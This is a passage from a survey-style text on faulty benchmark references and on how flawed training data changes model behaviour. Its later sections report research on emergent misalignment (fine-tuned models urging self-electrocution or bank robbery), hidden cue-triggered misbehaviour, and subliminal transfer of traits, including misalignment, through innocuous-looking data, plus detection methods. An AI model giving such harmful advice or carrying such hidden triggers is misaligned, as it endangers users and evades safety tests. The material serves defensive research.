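A real example comes from word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) scored the same predictions against the original test labels, an earlier correction and the paper's own further correction, for which three lexicographers reviewed disputed labels and changed 211 of them.

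| System | Original labels | Earlier correction | New correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC (specialised) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH (specialised) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH had the highest score on the original labels but was 10 points behind the language models on the corrected ones. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the specialised systems still share some of the errors in the test labels. A panel built around GPT-5.5 had selected the labels for review, which could have favoured that model. But Claude Fable 5, released after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the new correction, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

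### When people prefer the model's text to the reference

The same problem affects summaries, where the usual scores measure overlap with a reference. Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate summaries by a range of systems, mixed with the references from XSum and CNN/DM. Most systems scored higher than the references on both datasets. The table shows three sets of ratings for XSum.

| Summaries | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
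|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.97 | 4.28 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned on XSum | 0.57 | 3.85 |
| XSum references | 0.37 | 3.00 |

ROUGE-L, which rewards words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order, did not reflect these differences. Across the systems, its rank correlation with faithfulness on XSum was −0.27, so higher scores tended to go with less faithful summaries, though with fewer than 20 systems this could be due to chance. Overlap with a reference is informative about the qualities that the reference has. On CNN/DM, where the references were rated 0.84 for faithfulness, the correlation with faithfulness was +0.54. On XSum, ROUGE-L correlated strongly with coherence (0.71), a quality on which the references did fairly well.

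*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites another comparison in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries while reference-based scores pointed the other way.

When Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers for new summaries, annotators rated them about equal to Instruct Davinci's, so the original references' poor results don't mean that the models wrote better than people. Those references did badly because they weren't written as complete summaries of the articles.

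Even reference translations written by professionals no longer rank first. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined results from WMT, an annual translation competition in which experts mark the errors in each translation. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Depending on the pair and year, 19% to 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) gives an example from FLORES-200, a widely used test set, in which the reference leaves out information that two models' translations include.

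Here too, the ranking depends on which quality people judge. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that the best systems were more accurate than the human reference but still clearly less fluent. When it combined these qualities into one score, the reference and the two best systems were statistically tied.

It is less clear how much faulty references distort translation scores. Kim and colleagues report that replacing names in the references raised chrF, which measures overlapping sequences of characters, in 98% of segments and by 43 points on average. A wrong name should slightly reduce the overlap with a correct translation, so the altered references, which GPT-5.5 produced, probably differed from the originals in other ways.

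Kim and colleagues also used references with natural errors, scoring one human translation against another. They kept only segments in which the translation being scored had no marked errors. These translations averaged 59.9 chrF when the reference was also free of marked errors and 52.2 when it was not. But a score that doesn't use the reference was also lower for the segments with faulty references, so those segments may have been harder.

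### Checks that do not share the error

A check whose mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the data can catch more of those errors than a more accurate check. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 references contain the same error. A judge that is right about 95% of the references, but makes all 50 of its mistakes by accepting this error, catches half of the faulty ones. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the error, catches about 80. It also rejects about 180 sound references, so it is better used to select examples for human review than to delete them.

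One way to get independence is to compare a text with its source instead of with another text. Kim and colleagues scored translations with and without the reference, and treated a large gap between the two scores as a sign that the reference was faulty. When faulty references contained untranslated text or belonged to another sentence, they gave a larger gap than sound ones 85% to 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For references with swapped names, the figure was 52% with one of the scores, although the doubts about those references also apply here.

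Philippov and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they tested whether an outside judge can repair training data. They had frontier language models relabel SemCor, the standard training corpus for word senses, and retrained three older systems without changing their design. All three improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. The language models could correct the labels because they had learned what words mean mainly from text other than SemCor. Checking against the facts also helped in reinforcement learning, where correcting the BIRD queries worked but statistical corrections to the reward did not.

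A model from another developer is a cheaper check, but only partly independent. Khan and Misri had one relabel their test questions, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the existing labels. In about half of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it chose the option that trained models tended to confuse with the labelled one, which suggests that many of the remaining errors follow a pattern. Khan and Misri estimate that a 3.5% error rate in the training labels would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they followed a pattern. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because the second model also makes mistakes and, as Kohli's panel showed, models from different families share many errors.

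### A small trusted set

Carefully checking a few hundred examples is enough to find most common faults. If an error affects 5% of the references, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. For an error that affects 1%, such as copied translations in some datasets, the sample needs about 300. The checkers must also be able to recognise the error, and they may miss it if they see the reference without its source.

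Trusted examples can also be used in training. *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) analyses a two-step method. A model first learns useful features from a large set of cheap or noisy labels. A second model then learns the real task from a small trusted set, with those features as additional input. The final decision therefore comes from the trusted labels, and the noisy ones only help to describe the input.

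With n trusted examples, the excess error usually shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many examples. Robinson and colleagues prove that with enough noisy labels the error can shrink as 1/n, so reducing it tenfold takes only ten times as many trusted examples. In a typical case, the number of noisy labels has to grow with the square of n, so a thousand trusted examples would need something like a million noisy labels. Experiments on several tasks agreed with the theory.

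The proof assumes that features good for predicting the noisy labels are also good for the real task. A systematic error can break that assumption. If the noisy labels never distinguish between two departments, training on them does not push the model to learn features that separate the two, and the trusted set may be too small to teach those features.

Better references also make tests more reliable. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites evidence that high-quality references bring overlap scores significantly closer to human preferences. It uses summaries written by language models as references, because people had preferred such summaries to those of freelance writers up to 84% of the time. This avoids the faults of the old references but may introduce new ones, since models that write like the one that wrote the references would have an advantage.

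### Knowing how the data came about

The way a dataset was made often suggests what is wrong with it. XSum's references are the bold sentences that open BBC articles. Journalists have no reason to repeat all of that sentence's details further down, so many will be missing from the text the model receives. CNN/DM's references are the bullet points that accompany the articles. Zhang and colleagues quote a reference about an expensive handbag that doesn't name the brand, Hermes, until its last sentence. That order is harmless in a list but confusing in a paragraph. A developer who knows how the references were written can look for these faults before training instead of waiting for a filter to find them.

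Records of who wrote each label are useful for the same reason. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* points out that some annotators are consistently less reliable than others and that the same annotator's reliability can change with circumstances. Without names and dates, these patterns are hard to distinguish from the effects of item difficulty.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking for patterns in the items that two annotators labelled differently. If the disagreements are random, one annotator's label should not help predict the other's. If one annotator regularly marks rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions while the other labels them correctly, the two sets of labels will be related, and a model could learn the pattern. The test can miss patterns when few items have two labels. It also can't detect an error that both annotators make every time, because they never disagree on those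 items.

For complicated cases, Reidsma and Carletta recommend simulating the suspected errors and measuring their effect on the model. Khan and Misri's experiment with confusable labels is one such simulation. This method can only measure the damage from errors that someone already suspects.

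## What consistently flawed or biased data teaches beyond the task

Faulty references usually harm the task they were written for. Summaries with unsupported claims, for example, teach a model to invent facts when it summarizes. But a property shared across a whole dataset can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Fine-tuning on insecure computer code has led models to recommend violence, and fine-tuning one model on lists of numbers generated by another has passed on a preference for owls. A content filter could find the insecure code but not the preference for owls, because the numbers contain no detectable sign of it.

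### Bad answers that affect other questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment, where misalignment means harmful or deceptive behaviour by a model, not mismatched sentence pairs. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had security holes and no warning to the user. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

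How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions the team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 it had registered in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also describes two control datasets from the original study. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it, for example to teach a course on security. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, which suggested that the harm came from what the code implied about its writer's intentions.

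Wrong advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, and a filter is more likely to miss them.

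Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A model could learn each piece of bad advice separately, but making a malicious or sarcastic character more probable reduces its loss on all the examples at once, and also changes its answers to other questions. In support, the team found a feature inside GPT-4o that is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

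### How many models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models on insecure code, but only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both runs. Three others showed it in one of the two. It usually appeared late in training, like the damage from unknown facts. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

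They found that larger models were more susceptible and that only those above 200 billion parameters were consistently affected. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, which they trained on 13 harmful datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, scoring each by how far its rate rose towards 100%, so that a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Consistent effects in models well under 200 billion parameters may be due to the data, since most of the 13 datasets did not consist of code.

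Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral lost almost seven points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The team trained every model with LoRA, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The adapter could not be applied to part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which might explain why that model changed so little.

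The study also shows that a standard test can miss the damage. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions from the original study, but a discrimination score of 0.18.

### Diluting and reversing the damage

Real datasets contain both good and bad answers. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code caused only mild misalignment even at 75%. The toxic-character feature was already more active at 5%, a share at which the tests detected no change in behaviour.

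A little good data also seemed to reverse the effect. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, fine-tuning it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

These tests used ordinary questions, and Dubiński and colleagues found that testing this way can miss misalignment that remains. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

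The cue can also be a topic. In another dataset, 20% of the recipes contained poison, and these were all fish recipes. The model trained on it answered ordinary questions safely, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip. One of the original controls, insecure code that users had requested for teaching, was also less harmless than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on such code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing class materials.

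This is the same ability that lets a model keep French references or recognisable junk separate from clean text. Good chat answers teach the model when to behave well, but it can still behave badly when the input resembles the bad examples. Later training on good data helps more. After 10,000 good chat examples, GPT-4o's rate with the Python format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that format.

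### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

In the second finding, subliminal learning, the references have no visible fault. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers also passed on preferences through code, and misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment through numbers and worked mathematics.

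Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small training step on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the text is about. The simplest case shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. If training minimises the squared difference, the student's weights move in proportion to JᵀJΔ, and

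Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even when the outputs are only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step may not point the same way.

The proof covers a single step and a teacher with altered weights, but the teacher in the owl experiment was only given an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost no preference.

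This also helps explain why some preferences don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, including giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to Qwen2.5-7B's activations did not make it favour the animal, and students did not learn the preference either.

The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen student a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt (a standing instruction) used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it without adapters in a much smaller model in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, so adapters are not essential.

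### Faithful paraphrases

Numbers are unusual training text, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences in March 2026. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love one animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. One model judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. A second model checked a sample and rejected about 2% of the paraphrases the first had passed. Word filters removed any mention of the animal. The team then trained student models on 10,000 paraphrases and compared them with students whose teacher had not been told to love the animal.

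The preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher, and for eagles 11.1 points higher. For elephants and wolves it was only two to three points higher, and the result for owls could be due to chance.

The content of the sentences made little difference. When the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences hostile to them, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies", the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A model that rewrites training text could therefore pass on its own preferences even if it preserves the meaning of every page.

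### Whether the two models must share a base

Rewriters and students often come from different model families, which should weaken the effect. Tang and colleagues measured how much by training students on number sequences from teachers that differed from them in various ways. The table shows how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
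|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but it was usually weak. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also came after training so long that it had damaged the student's general language ability.

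Traits may transfer between different models more easily with other kinds of training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that transfer between models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Tang and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. With this method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for animal names even if no animal appears in the text.

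### Filtering by influence instead of content

If the content gives no clue, a developer can instead estimate how much each example contributes to the unwanted behaviour. This is called training data attribution. A common score is

influence = g(example)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(behaviour)

Here g(example) is the gradient of the loss on a training example, and g(behaviour) is the gradient on an answer that shows the behaviour. The matrix H adjusts for how sharply the loss changes in each direction. A high score means learning the example also makes the behaviour more likely. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC or simply measure the angle between the two gradients.

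Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied attribution to emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. A model trained on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing a random 20% hardly changed it. The remaining examples were still harmful, and training on a random 5% of the bad advice (about 295 examples) produced about the same rate as training on all of it. Attribution can therefore rank bad examples by influence, but removing only the most influential ones does much less than removing them all.

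*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, September 2026) found attribution unreliable for this task. The team tested three methods on three models, with three animals each. EK-FAC worked best, especially when applied to single tokens rather than whole examples. For a Qwen model and dogs, training on only the highest-scoring tenth of tokens produced as strong a preference as training on the full dataset. But when EK-FAC ranked whole examples, students trained on the top and bottom tenths showed no clear difference in three of the nine model-animal combinations. The two simpler methods failed more often, and the team found no consistent explanation for which cases worked.

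Divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens, were usually a better guide. Finding them requires comparable teachers with other preferences, and a developer who receives only a dataset will not have those teachers.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

Attribution also requires an example of the unwanted behaviour, so it can't find a trait that nobody suspects. In October 2026, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to do so in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. One teacher writes datasets for several unrelated tasks, and each dataset fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model. The changes in weights should vary with the task, except for the part that comes from the teacher's trait. If Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how much the changes vary, the method estimates the trait's direction as

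S⁻¹Δ̄

Suppose the trait moves the weights by 1 on average along its direction, with a variance of 0.01, and coding skill moves them by 5, with a variance of 4. The average change points mostly towards coding. If the two vary independently, the method divides each average by its variance, giving 100 for the trait and 1.25 for coding.

The team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including lists of names, worked reasoning and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. In every case they show, they could remove enough of the direction to eliminate the animal preference without hurting performance on the task. Moving the weights much further along the same line made the model mention the animal even when answering questions such as what the capital of France is. This damages the model, but it reveals the trait to someone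 who doesn't know what to look for.

The method returns a direction even when no hidden trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait affects all the tasks similarly. The experiment suited this assumption because the teacher had the same instruction to love an animal every time, but the method might miss a trait that appears only in certain contexts. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes another approach, which compares a single student's change in weights with directions that represent words in the base model, without needing the training data.

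### What a content filter can still do

Content filters remain useful against emergent misalignment because the bad answers appear in the training data. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad career advice in equal parts, WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly. Subtle errors in medicine or code would be harder to recognise.

In subliminal learning, filtering text by its content can remove open references to a trait but not the trait itself. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for unwanted traits. Generating the text with a model from a different family than the student should reduce the risk further, though Tang and colleagues' results show that this would not always eliminate the risk.

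The practical danger is hard to judge from these experiments. Most of them concern favourite animals, and many of those preferences transferred weakly or not at all. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. In the number and paraphrase tests, every example came from the same biased teacher, whereas an ordinary dataset mixes text from many writers. Still, misalignment did transfer in the original study, which is a reason not to dismiss the risk. Testing the writing model may also miss a harmful trait if that model misbehaves only when the prompt contains the right cue, as the model trained on fish recipes did.
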